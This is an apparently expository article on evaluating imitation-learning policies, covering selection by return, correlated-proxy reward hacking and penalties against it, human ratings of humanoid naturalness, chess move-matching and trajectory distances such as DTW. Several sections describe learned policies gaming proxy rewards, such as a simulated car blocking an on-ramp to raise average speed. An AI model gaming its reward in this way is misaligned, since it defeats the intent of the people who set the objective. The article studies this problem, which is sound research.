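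A researcher who saves 20 checkpoints for each of 25 combinations chooses among 500 scores, and the highest is probably partly due to luck. Testing the chosen policy on new episodes would remove that part of the surplus. The rest is not necessarily exploitation, since a cloned policy might beat an inconsistent expert by averaging out the expert's random errors.

Selecting by return also overstates how well a method works when no reward exists, which is the situation imitation learning is meant for. On the Adroit tasks, all three methods had much lower returns when the simulated researchers had to choose without the reward, for instance by comparing the policy's states with the expert's.

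### Adding the task reward to the objective

Some methods train on the task reward and the demonstrations together. Their objective has the general form

objective = mean task reward − λ · distance from the expert

where λ sets the weight of imitation. Exceeding the expert may be exactly what the researchers want here, but they may get much less imitation than the objective appears to promise.

In the walking example, a policy that hops for a share h of its steps and walks for the rest has a mean reward of 1 + 0.2h and a total variation distance of h from the expert. If the distance is penalised with weight λ, the objective is 1 + (0.2 − λ)h. The best policy never hops when λ is 0.21 and always hops when λ is 0.19, so a small change in the weight can replace a perfect imitation with a policy that shares no behaviour with the expert. Other measures of distance can make the transition more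 gradual, but the outcome still depends on how the weight compares with the reward for leaving the expert's behaviour.

Researchers may instead train a policy by imitation and then continue training it on the task reward alone, which corresponds to setting λ to 0 in the second stage. The demonstrations then determine only the policy that stage starts from.

### Exploiting the discriminator

A policy trained purely to imitate by an adversarial method still maximises a reward, which the discriminator provides. That reward is a proxy for resemblance to the expert, and it can be wrong. The discriminator learns from a limited set of demonstrations and from the policy's behaviour so far. If it overrates a movement found in neither, the policy gets more reward by producing that movement. Further training of the discriminator should correct the error, but only if there is enough of it.

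A related method provides evidence that this happens. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) trains a policy on a task reward minus a penalty for departing from the occupancy measure of a reference policy, such as a behavioural clone. For each state-action pair, a discriminator estimates the ratio of the share of time the policy spends there to the share the reference policy spends there. If the reference policy never visits a pair that the policy does visit, the true ratio is infinite, so an accurate discriminator would make the penalty large enough to deter the policy from such pairs.

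Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that policies trained this way still visited some pairs that the reference policy never visits. They traced the problem to the discriminator, which received only a few updates in each round of training and so underestimated the ratios. When they trained it more thoroughly, the policies spent significantly less time on these pairs. They observed no such pairs in two of their environments, but caution that the discriminator may have missed rare events.

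More data improves the estimated ratio slowly. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the ratio's average error. The part of the bound that depends on sample size shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of that size, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. The average is over pairs that the reference policy visits, so the bound gives little assurance about unfamiliar pairs, which are the ones a policy would exploit.

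This evidence is indirect for pure imitation, because in these experiments the task reward pushed the policy away from the reference behaviour and the weak discriminator only failed to prevent this. Hussenot and colleagues did find that the total reward from the discriminator was a poor guide for selecting imitation policies. They attribute this to the discriminator changing during training, which makes its scores hard to compare between training runs or stages of one run.

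### A proxy that is reliable only near the reference policy

The task reward and the discriminator's reward are both proxies, measurable rewards that stand in for what people want. Laidlaw and colleagues formally describe when a proxy can be trusted. They observe that designers usually choose a reward with a familiar range of behaviour in mind. The reward works within that range but may fail outside it.

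In one example of reward exploitation, a learned policy controls some of the cars in a simulation of an on-ramp joining a highway. The true aim is a short average commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on speed alone stops its car on the on-ramp permanently. Highway traffic no longer has to slow down for merging cars, so the average speed rises, while the cars trapped behind the stopped one never complete their journeys.

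To define a good proxy, Laidlaw and colleagues first put both rewards on a common scale. For each reward, they subtract its mean under the reference policy and divide by its standard deviation there. Writing the rescaled rewards as z_proxy and z_true, and ρ_ref for the reference policy's occupancy measure, the correlation is

c = Σ ρ_ref(s, a) · z_proxy(s, a) · z_true(s, a)

The proxy qualifies if c is greater than 0, and c depends only on the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. Cars so rarely stop indefinitely on a ramp in normal driving that this behaviour has almost no effect on c.

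Reward hacking then means that a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition is easier to apply than the one by Skalse and colleagues because it compares the optimised policy with only one alternative, the policy the designer could have used instead.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the change in true reward. Let gain_proxy and gain_true be the policy's improvements over the reference policy in mean reward per step, measured in the standard deviations above. Then

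gain_true ≥ [gain_proxy − √(1 − c²) · √χ²] / c

The term χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures:

χ² = Σ [ρ_policy(s, a) − ρ_ref(s, a)]² / ρ_ref(s, a)

Dividing by ρ_ref gives heavy weight to time spent on pairs that are rare under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy divides its time among three pairs, with shares of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. A policy that moves a tenth of its time from the first pair to the second has a divergence of 0.04. If it moves that time to the third pair, the divergence is 10.02. The total variation distance is 0.1 in both cases. If the policy visits a pair that the reference policy never does, the divergence is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

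The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward, c · z_true, and a leftover part, z_proxy − c · z_true. Under the reference policy, the leftover part has mean 0 and variance 1 − c². A new policy can raise that mean by changing how often it visits each pair, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the rise is at most √(1 − c²) · √χ². Any gain in the proxy beyond that limit must come from the part that follows the true reward.

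If the correlation c is 0.8, the factor √(1 − c²) is 0.6. A policy with a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1 is then guaranteed a true gain of at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. For a policy with a proxy gain of 2 and a divergence of 25, the lower bound is (2 − 0.6 × √25)/0.8 = −1.25, so it may have lost true reward even though its proxy gain is twice as large.

The same algebra shows that a proxy gain, measured in standard deviations of the reward across individual steps, cannot exceed √χ². A policy that beats the reference policy by three standard deviations must therefore have a χ² divergence of at least 9. The standard deviation across steps can be much larger than the spread of mean returns across episodes.

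In some tasks, the theorem's lower bound is zero or less for every policy, even though some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward. The theorem also does not give the value of c, which depends on the unknown true reward.

### Experiments with an occupancy penalty

The theorem suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues call this method occupancy-regularised policy optimisation, or ORPO, and tested it in five environments:

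- In the traffic simulator, the reference policy is a clone of a standard model of human driving.
- In a simulation of the COVID-19 pandemic, the policy sets the level of restrictions. The proxy leaves out their political cost, and the reference policy is a clone of strategies that include real governments' responses.
- In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the policy doses insulin. The true reward measures the patient's health, the proxy favours cheap treatment, and the reference policy is a clone of a conventional controller.
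- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.
- In the chatbot task, a small model of human preferences serves as the proxy, and a much larger one stands in for the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the scales differ between environments. Both penalties use the chi-squared divergence, one on the policy's choice of actions in each state and the other on its occupancy of state-action pairs.

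| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with action penalty | Proxy with occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,290 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −74,800 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as action penalty | not tested |

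Training on the proxy alone led to reward hacking in all five tasks. In the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, training started from the cloned policy, so a good initial imitation did not prevent reward hacking. The traffic policy's final loss was 25 times that of the clone it started from.

The occupancy penalty improved on the reference policy in every environment where the two penalties differ. In the insulin task, the action penalty failed because the effects of small changes in behaviour accumulate. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The guarantee for behavioural cloning is weaker for the same reason, since similar actions can still lead to different occupancy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, penalties on actions alone cannot guarantee an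 improvement. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two penalties are equivalent.

True reward depended heavily on the weight of the penalty. In the traffic task, an occupancy weight of 0.00004 gave a median true reward of −1,150. At half that weight, the median was −1,350, but the standard deviation across runs was 30,280, so some runs must have failed badly. At a quarter of the original weight, the median was −54,350, nearly as bad as with no penalty. This jump resembles the one in the walking example, where the best policy switches from never hopping to always hopping.

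A stronger penalty was not always safer. In the insulin task, the largest weight on the occupancy penalty produced a policy that scored −113,300, worse than the reference policy. The theorem rules out such a result when optimisation is exact and the policy stays within the reference policy's range, so the shortfall presumably comes from approximations in training.

Two design choices limit what the table shows. The experimenters tuned the training to make hacking occur when no penalty was applied, so the results demonstrate the problem but do not measure how common it is. They also report each method at the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward. Choosing the weight this way is itself a form of selection by return, and it is impossible when the true reward is unknown.

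### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues address the uncertainty about the true reward directly. They consider every reward function that has a given correlation c with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. For a particular policy, the worst case has an exact formula. In the same units as before, it is

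worst gain_true = c · gain_proxy − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − gain_proxy²)

The first term is the part of the true reward that follows the proxy. The square root contains the divergence that the proxy gain does not account for, and the worst case assumes all of this remaining change is harmful. For the policy with a proxy gain of 2 and a divergence of 25, the worst case is 1.6 − 0.6 × √21 = −1.15, a slightly tighter limit than the earlier −1.25. For the policy with a gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, it rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

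A second version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration, with unknown weights. This assumption excludes implausible worst cases and shows which features a policy neglects.

Liu and colleagues compared these methods with ORPO in the same five environments, with five runs each. Policies trained with these methods had better worst-case rewards, as expected since the methods optimise for them, and remained competitive on the true reward. The worst-case calculation also leaves out any trajectories that contain pairs the reference policy never visits, because the worst case there has no limit. They report the time spent on such pairs separately.

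A broader test used 1,000 randomly drawn sets of feature weights at each of several correlations. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, the general worst-case method had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The version with known features did better at certain correlations, but its advantage shrank when the true reward used features absent from training. As the correlation fell, the methods' average rewards became more similar and their results varied more.

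The method needs a value for c. Liu and colleagues tried several and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. Unlike Laidlaw and colleagues' choice of penalty weight, this selection does not require the true reward. But if the real correlation is lower than the chosen value, the guarantee may not hold.

### High return far from the expert

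The correlated-proxy account applies to the evaluation of imitation policies if the expert is the reference policy, the benchmark's reward is the proxy and the expert's intent is the true reward. The benchmark's reward may be a good guide to intent within the expert's range of behaviour. For example, when a person steers the walker carefully so that it can carry hot drinks, faster steps may also be steadier. The demonstrations contain no evidence about whether this still holds for a gait twice as fast. A high return from behaviour far outside the expert's range is therefore the least trustworthy result, even though it comes first in a ranking by return.

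A negative lower bound means only that the true reward may have fallen, which does not prove exploitation. Departures from the reference policy can also be improvements. In the pandemic simulation, the policy trained on the true reward scored −2.65, against −12.26 for the clone, so it must have behaved differently from the clone. To show that the stopped car on the on-ramp was exploiting its reward, Laidlaw and colleagues had to measure commute times as well as average speed and the distance from normal driving.

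## Experiments in which return and resemblance to humans came apart

Several research groups have measured return and resemblance to people in the same experiment. Some of the clearest differences between the two come from simulated humanoids, because almost anyone can compare a humanoid's movements with a person's. In the two humanoid studies below, the high-scoring policies learned only from the task reward. The results therefore show aspects of behaviour that return doesn't measure, but they don't show how often policies trained purely by imitation go wrong.

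### Rolling up the stairs

*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) introduced Puppeteer, a method for controlling a humanoid with 56 joints. A tracking agent first learns to reproduce 836 motion-capture recordings of people, transferred to the humanoid's body. A second agent then learns each task from its reward, but acts only by setting target positions for the head, hands and feet. The tracking agent stays fixed during this stage, so every movement passes through a controller trained on human motion. The main comparison method, TD-MPC2, uses the same learning algorithm without the recordings, and its single agent controls all the joints directly.

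Both methods learned eight tasks, with three training runs each. Three tasks (stand, walk and run) used only the body's own sensors. In the other five, which also used camera images, the humanoid ran down a corridor, jumped hurdles, avoided walls, crossed gaps or climbed stairs, and its reward was proportional to its forward speed. An episode ended after 500 steps, or earlier if anything but a foot touched the floor. Without this contact rule, TD-MPC2's behaviour became highly unrealistic, so the rule excluded some of the least human movements from the comparison.

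TD-MPC2 and Puppeteer earned comparable returns on every task except the stairs, where TD-MPC2 scored higher because it moved forward faster. But TD-MPC2 learned to "roll" up the steps, while Puppeteer walked, so Puppeteer would rank higher if the standard were human movement.

The researchers showed 46 students ten pairs of clips, two pairs for each visual task. Each clip lasted about ten seconds, and the two methods appeared in random order. The students chose the clip that looked more "natural" and "human-like", or said the two were equal.

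| Task | Puppeteer more natural | Equal | TD-MPC2 more natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 90 | 2 | 0 |
| Hurdles | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Walls | 89 | 2 | 1 |
| Gaps | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Stairs | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| All answers | 449 (97.6%) | 9 (2.0%) | 2 (0.4%) |

The paper's main text describes the preference as especially pronounced on the stairs, but by its own counts the students were most divided on that task. The other four tasks are stronger evidence that return and resemblance to humans can differ, because the two methods had nearly the same return on them, yet the students were almost unanimous in their preference.

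The paper also reports two numerical proxies for naturalness, but only for the hurdles task, and gives the mean and standard deviation of each over the three training runs.

| Proxy | TD-MPC2 | Puppeteer |
|---|---|---|
| Average episode length during training (steps) | 70.7 ± 5.5 | 100.6 ± 1.0 |
| Average torso height at the end of training (cm) | 85.9 ± 4.7 | 96 ± 0.2 |

TD-MPC2's torso was about 10 cm lower, which suggests a crouched gait. Episode length is harder to interpret because the average includes early episodes, so it depends on how quickly each method learned as well as how long the humanoid avoided a fall. A stiff arm or a limp might not affect either proxy.

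### Human-like movement at a lower return

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison. Its method, FB-CPR, trains a humanoid before anyone specifies a task. During training, a discriminator rewards movement that resembles a collection of 8,902 motion-capture recordings, about 29 hours long. The model also learns to predict which states each of its many policies will visit. Given a new reward function, it can use these predictions to choose a policy within seconds, without further training. The comparison algorithm, TD3, trained a new policy from scratch for every task.

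The tests consisted of 45 reward functions, for behaviours such as walking, crawling and raising the arms, and 50 poses to reach. On the reward tasks, TD3 had an average return of 249.74, and FB-CPR had 151.68, about 61% of TD3's. FB-CPR came closest on standing and ordinary locomotion, with 89% and 87% of TD3's return. It reached 57% on raising the arms, 38% on the single jumping task and 16% on the handstand.

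Fifty people then compared clips of the two methods, judging whether each policy had accomplished its task and, separately, which one moved more naturally. On the reward tasks, they found similar success rates despite the large gap in return, and rated FB-CPR as more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. On the pose tasks, TD3's automatically measured success rate was near 100% and FB-CPR's was 48%, but the raters found FB-CPR more human-like in 69% of cases and TD3 in 6%.

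Tirinzoni and colleagues attribute the result on the reward tasks to underspecified reward functions. A reward for raised hands, for example, may not specify the posture of the rest of the body. Nothing in TD3's training favours a human posture, whereas the motion recordings push FB-CPR towards one.

The missing 39% of return has causes other than human-likeness. TD3 trained on each test reward, while FB-CPR trained on none of them. Comparing TD3's best result from five training runs with FB-CPR's average over five also widens the gap. A larger FB-CPR model reached 72% of TD3's return, so part of the shortfall came from limited capacity. An older version of the algorithm, which did not use the motion recordings, had an average return of only 24.47, so imitating people raised return for this type of learner. Measuring how much human-likeness reduces return would require training the same algorithm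 on each reward with and without a penalty for unnatural movement.

### An imitator that outscored its expert

Unlike TD-MPC2 and TD3, CILO is an imitation method and never receives the task reward during training. *Explorative Imitation Learning* (Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) introduces the method, which learns from recordings of the expert's states without its actions. One model infers the expert's actions by estimating which action leads from one state to the next. The policy then clones the inferred actions, with random variation that shrinks as the predictions improve. A discriminator selects the policy's most expert-like attempts as further training data for the action model.

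The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning. CILO scored higher than its expert in two of five tasks.

| Task | Expert's return | CILO's return | CILO's normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,545 ± 76 | 6,091 ± 801 | 1.10 |
| Swimmer | 259.5 ± 1.9 | 334.6 ± 3.5 | 1.29 |
| Hopper | 3,590 ± 2 | 3,589 ± 178 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,562 ± 181 | 7,101 ± 90 | 0.94 |

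The surplus in Ant is about 546 points by these figures, although the paper's text gives 484. Either amount is less than one standard deviation of CILO's return. In a separate comparison of training procedures, two versions of CILO scored 5,610 and 5,581, barely above the expert. The result is much clearer for Swimmer, a three-segment figure that swims through a fluid, where the surplus of 75 points is more than 20 times the standard deviation. CILO's policy is therefore not a copy of the expert, but the return does not show how it differs.

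Gavenski and colleagues only partly compared CILO's movements with the expert's. In Ant, they computed a path signature for each trajectory, a fixed-length list of numbers that summarises how the state changes over time. The distance between CILO's signatures and the expert's shrank during training as return rose. They also plotted the actions chosen in Ant and HalfCheetah over 50 episodes. In both tasks, CILO's distribution of actions differed from the expert's, with more variation around the typical actions. Neither comparison covers Swimmer, so it is unclear whether CILO swam with the expert's stroke at a higher speed or found another stroke.

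They suggest that exploration explains the two surpluses, but they did not test this directly. They also chose not to report how accurately the policy predicts the expert's actions, because high accuracy doesn't necessarily lead to a high reward. This makes sense if the aim is to match the expert's result, but accuracy would have been evidence about whether the policy acts like the expert.

Gavenski and colleagues found that candidate experts with similar scores behaved very differently, which is further evidence that return does not determine behaviour. All the imitation methods learned better from the less hectic experts.

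### Robot swarms, in simulation and on the floor

Kraus and Kuckling (2026), in *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, recorded return and watched what the robots did. They gave a swarm of three wheeled robots six missions. For each one, a person demonstrated the behaviour in simulation with high-level commands, such as stopping or moving at random. A version of GAIL then learned a policy that each robot could run on its own sensor readings. Its discriminator compared the policy with the demonstrations using robot actions and 23 numbers describing the whole swarm, including average speed and how closely the robots grouped. In parallel experiments, the demonstrations came from policies trained on each mission's reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

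In the Full Speed mission, the reward was the swarm's average forward speed. In the human demonstrations, the robots drove straight ahead until they met an obstacle, then turned on the spot, which earned nothing. The imitators steered around obstacles without stopping and scored higher than the demonstrations. They still resembled the demonstrations in covering the whole arena. The PPO policies instead drove in tight circles, and so did their imitators.

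Kraus and Kuckling regard the missing turns as a failure of imitation that needs further study, even though their absence improved the score. But an imitator that drops the turns may serve the demonstrator's purpose better than an exact copy would, because the mission was to move as fast as possible and the turns came from the simulator's command for random movement.

In Foraging, robots earned 10 points each time they collected a virtual item in one zone or delivered it to another. Human demonstrations usually scored more than 150 points by driving between the zones. The imitators learned to move much faster than untrained policies, but still moved at random. Moving faster made accidental collections and deliveries more likely, so the imitators earned some of their reward without reproducing the demonstrated behaviour.

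Return could also understate what a policy had learned. In Dispersion, where robots had to spread out, trained policies scored only slightly better than random ones, because the score depended mostly on where the robots started. Kraus and Kuckling still saw more structured movement after training, with robots moving apart if they had started too close together. In Controlled Speed, by contrast, return and resemblance were both poor. The demonstrated robots held a steady 0.1 metres per second, while the imitators alternated between stopping and moving, and scored worse than before training.

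Tests on real robots covered five of the missions, excluding Foraging, in an arena half the size. The behaviours remained recognisable, apart from one Dispersion policy that gathered the robots together, but some of the returns changed. Whenever a collision threatened, a safety program overrode the learned policy and turned the robot on the spot. This interfered with Full Speed and with a mission in which the robots had to gather. It seems to have helped in Controlled Speed, where the robots scored better than in simulation. Software outside a policy can therefore change the policy's return.

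The researchers judged behaviour themselves by visual inspection, without independent raters or a distance measure. They plot the returns but give no table of averages. They also acknowledge that the discriminator's inputs overlap with the rewards. Average speed, for example, is both an input to the discriminator and the reward in Full Speed, so information about the reward may have leaked into training.

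### Strong chess and human chess

In chess, researchers can measure resemblance to humans without raters, because millions of human games are on record. A program's playing strength corresponds to return. The usual measure of resemblance is move-matching accuracy, which *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) defines as how often a system correctly predicts the move a human made.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a family of neural networks that learned to predict human chess moves from games between people. Each network learned from players in a particular range of Elo ratings, the standard scale of chess skill. Maia's design came from AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. The researchers removed the search because they found that it made predictions of human moves worse, although it is important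 for strong play.

Maia predicted human moves with an accuracy of 46% to just over 52%. The lowest figure came from using the network trained on players rated 1900 to predict the moves of players rated 1100. That 46% matched the best result of any version of Stockfish or Leela, two much stronger chess programs, at any human skill level. For players rated 1100, *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that Maia predicted more than 50% of moves and Stockfish about 35%. The gap is narrower at higher ratings because strong players find the best moves more often.

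Stockfish therefore ranks above Maia in strength but below it in agreement with human moves. An imitator of weak players has to reproduce their mistakes. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes the objective of Maia-2, a later version that covers all skill levels with one network, as matching human play at a given level, including mistakes. Stockfish, like TD3, was not designed to imitate anyone, so the comparison shows that strength and resemblance differ, but it does not show that imitators tend to drift towards strong play.

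Accuracy in predicting human moves has continued to rise. *Otter* (2026) quotes 53.25% for Maia-2 and reports 55.23% for its own model, which also uses the course of the game and the players' clocks. *Chessformer* (2026) reports 57.1% for the largest Maia-3 model. On the same test set as Maia-3, an earlier system called Allie reached 55.7% without search and 55.9% with it, so search does not always reduce accuracy. The scores for Otter and Maia-3 come from different test sets and are not directly comparable.

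In the most recent result, from *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), a model that takes account of the players' remaining time was compared with Maia-3 on 1.49 million positions. It beat Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points when the player was in critical time trouble. When the researchers shuffled the model's information about time, 4.3 of the 4.92 points disappeared. The comparison still somewhat favours the new model, because Maia-3's training data excluded most positions in which the player was in such time trouble. According to *UniMaia* (2026), benchmarks also commonly leave out the opening moves and moves made under severe time pressure, so a reported accuracy also depends on which human decisions the test includes.

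All these figures measure agreement with players in general, or with players at a given level. Imitating a particular player is harder. *Matilda* (2026) cites earlier work in which further training on one person's games raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 games from that person. With about 1,000 games, the adapted model was often worse than the general one. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) adapted Maia-2 to individual players and improved average accuracy by only 0.5%. The paper concludes that move accuracy is a limited way to evaluate an imitation of someone's style.

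### What human raters can judge

Human raters of movement face a similar limit. They have watched people move all their lives, so they can judge naturalness, or whether a movement looks like something a person would do. To judge fidelity to a particular expert, they would also need to know how that expert moves. Raters in the Puppeteer study were asked which clip "looks more like the behavior of a real human", without reference to any particular person.

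Ratings of how human a movement looks can misjudge fidelity to an expert who moves unusually. Raters who don't know that the walker has to carry hot drinks may prefer an ordinary brisk stride to the demonstrator's slow, level one. They would also probably mark down a faithful copy of an expert with a limp. For the four-legged Ant, raters have no human gait to compare with. Showing raters the expert's own clip beside the two candidates would let them judge fidelity, but they would miss small differences in timing or motor force.

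Showing clips in pairs makes the raters' task easier, but their answers are then relative. A 97.6% preference for Puppeteer shows only that it looked more natural than TD-MPC2. FB-CPR won most of its comparisons too, yet Tirinzoni and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes moves unnaturally, particularly when falling or standing. Neither study reports comparing its policies with recordings of real people, which would have shown how much room for improvement remained. These percentages also don't measure the size of a difference, because every rater may choose a gait that is slightly but visibly better.

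The choice of clips also limits the conclusions. A ten-second clip shows a gait clearly but will probably miss a rare failure. If a policy stumbles once every five minutes on average, only about one clip in 30 will contain a stumble. The number of clips can matter more than the number of raters. The 46 students in the Puppeteer study all judged the same ten pairs, so their 460 answers are not independent comparisons of the two methods. A majority preferred Puppeteer in every pair. If neither method were more natural and the pairs were independent, the probability of this would be 1 in 1,024. If the two pairs from each task were so alike that they counted as one, it would be 1 in 32. Clips from further training runs would strengthen the evidence, but having more students watch the same clips would not change either figure.

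The wording of the question also affects the result. If raters judge only which clip is "better", they may reward speed, success or grace, and nobody can separate these afterwards. Tirinzoni and colleagues avoided this by asking about success and naturalness separately. For the poses, TD3's success rate was 11% lower when judged by raters than when measured automatically, while FB-CPR's was 6% higher. The automatic measure counted a pose as reached if the humanoid attained it at any moment, and raters evidently did not consider some of TD3's poses successful.

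## Comparing a single rollout with a demonstration

A distance between recordings can measure how closely a policy follows a particular demonstration, which human raters who have never seen the expert cannot judge. The evaluator runs the policy for one episode and records the states it passes through. This recording, called the rollout, is a time series like the demonstration. Each time step has a list of numbers, such as the angles of the walker's joints.

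The evaluator then has to choose which steps to compare with each other and how to combine the differences into one number. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the steps of the demonstration and y₁, …, yₘ the steps of the rollout, and let d(i, j) be the Euclidean distance between xᵢ and yⱼ.

### Four measures and what they ignore

Mean Euclidean distance compares the two recordings at the same time step and averages the results:

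E = [d(1, 1) + d(2, 2) + … + d(n, n)] / n

This measure counts a correct but late movement as wrong. It also doesn't show how the error is distributed over time. A knee that is off by 0.1 radians for 100 steps has the same average error as one that is off by 1 radian for ten steps and perfect for the other 90. The recordings must be the same length, which is a problem when the walker falls early. If the comparison stops at the fall, a walker that copies ten steps perfectly and then collapses has a distance of 0.

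Dynamic time warping (DTW) first stretches the recordings in time so that they match as well as possible. An alignment pairs the first steps of both recordings, then moves forward by one step in either recording or in both, until it pairs the last steps. The DTW cost is the smallest total distance that any such alignment can achieve. A computer does not have to try every alignment, because the best one up to the pair (i, j) must extend the best one up to a neighbouring pair:

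D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min[D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1)]

The calculation starts from D(1, 1) = d(1, 1), treats entries outside the table as infinite, and ends with the DTW cost, D(n, m).

DTW ignores timing. A walker that holds each of the expert's poses for two steps instead of one moves at half the expert's speed but has a DTW cost of 0. If the expert walks slowly to avoid spilling hot drinks, a policy that rushes through the same poses could score as well as one that keeps the expert's pace. The cost is also a sum, so it tends to be higher for longer recordings unless the evaluator divides by their length.

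The discrete Fréchet distance uses the same alignments but scores each one by its largest distance instead of its total:

F(i, j) = max{d(i, j), min[F(i − 1, j), F(i, j − 1), F(i − 1, j − 1)]}

Like DTW, it ignores timing, but it measures only the largest deviation. A single twitch in an otherwise perfect rollout therefore scores the same as an error of that size at every step.

Spectral arc length measures the smoothness of one recording, usually from its speed over time. The evaluator computes it separately for the rollout and the demonstration, then compares the two values. A Fourier transform breaks the speed down into oscillations of different frequencies. Let V₀, …, V_K be the strengths of these oscillations at evenly spaced frequencies, divided by the strength at frequency zero. The measure is the length of the curve through these strengths, with a minus sign:

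SAL = −Σₖ √[(1/K)² + (Vₖ − Vₖ₋₁)²]

In a smooth movement, the strengths fall quickly and stay low. Strengths of 1, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 give a value of −1.62, while the more irregular strengths 1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5 give −2.70. Values nearer zero indicate smoother movement, but the best value for an imitator is the expert's own.

A policy can make the wrong movement and still match the expert's spectral arc length exactly. The calculation uses the strength of each frequency in the speed signal, divided by the strength at frequency zero. Playing a recording backwards doesn't change these strengths, and halving the speed at every step halves them all, so neither changes the result.

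### A late copy and a motionless one

Suppose the expert lifts a foot and puts it down again, with the foot at heights 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 over five time steps. Rollout A makes the same movement one time step late, so its recording ends before the foot returns to the ground. Rollout B holds the foot still at a height of 1.

| | Heights | Mean Euclidean distance | DTW cost | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
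| Expert | 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rollout A (one step late) | 0, 0, 1, 2, 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Rollout B (motionless) | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 3 | 1 |

The motionless foot, B, has a lower mean Euclidean distance from the expert than the late copy, A. A is off by 1 at four of the five steps, while B is off by 1 at only three, because the expert's foot is at B's height at the other two. This can happen because a late copy can be wrong at most steps, even though its movement is right, while a foot held at an average height is never far from the expert's.

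DTW reverses this ranking. The table below gives D(i, j) for rollout A, with the expert's heights down the side and A's heights across the top.

| | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **2** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **1** | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **0** | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The best alignment pairs the expert's first 0 with both of A's zeros, then 1 with 1, 2 with 2 and 1 with 1. These heights all match, so they add nothing to the distance. The expert's final 0 pairs with A's last height, 1, which gives A a distance of 1. B has a distance of 3 because the expert's heights of 0, 2 and 0 each have to pair with a 1.

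The Fréchet distance does not distinguish the two rollouts, because the largest unavoidable error is 1 for both. Spectral arc length is undefined for B, because B's speed is always zero and the calculation would divide by zero.

Some versions of DTW allow the alignment to stop before the end of the demonstration, so that a late rollout is not penalised for being unfinished. A's cost then falls from 1 to 0. But B's cost also falls, from 3 to 1, because B now has to match only the expert's first two steps. A foot that rises to 1 and stays there, with heights 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, would have a cost of 0 despite never finishing the movement. Limiting how far the alignment can stretch either recording would make such low costs harder to achieve.

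### A robot that a person carried through a backflip

Li, Vlastelica and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations*, had to compare badly aligned recordings. A person carried a small four-legged robot, Solo 8, through four movements while cameras tracked its body but not its legs. The motors were off, so the demonstrations may include movements the robot can't make by itself. They trained policies with two adversarial methods, using 20 recordings of each movement. The new method, WASABI, uses a discriminator that approximates the Wasserstein distance between the policy's movements and the demonstrations. The older one, LSGAN, trains its discriminator to output 1 for the demonstrations and −1 for the policy.

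Li and colleagues rejected step-by-step distance because it could heavily penalise a policy that copied part of a movement perfectly but out of step. They used a version of DTW that limits which steps can be matched, can skip some steps and can end early. For each policy, they compared 20 rollouts with all 20 demonstrations and averaged the distances. They also calculated the distance for a robot that never moves.

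| Movement | WASABI | LSGAN | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaping forward | 131.7 ± 16.4 | 155.3 ± 18.1 | 216.4 |
| Wave-like gait | 247.3 ± 11.6 | 230.9 ± 6.0 | 460.2 |
| Rising onto the hind legs | 351.1 ± 88.6 | 678.2 ± 6.7 | 494.4 |
| Backflip | 477.4 ± 56.8 | 813.8 ± 19.8 | 877.7 |

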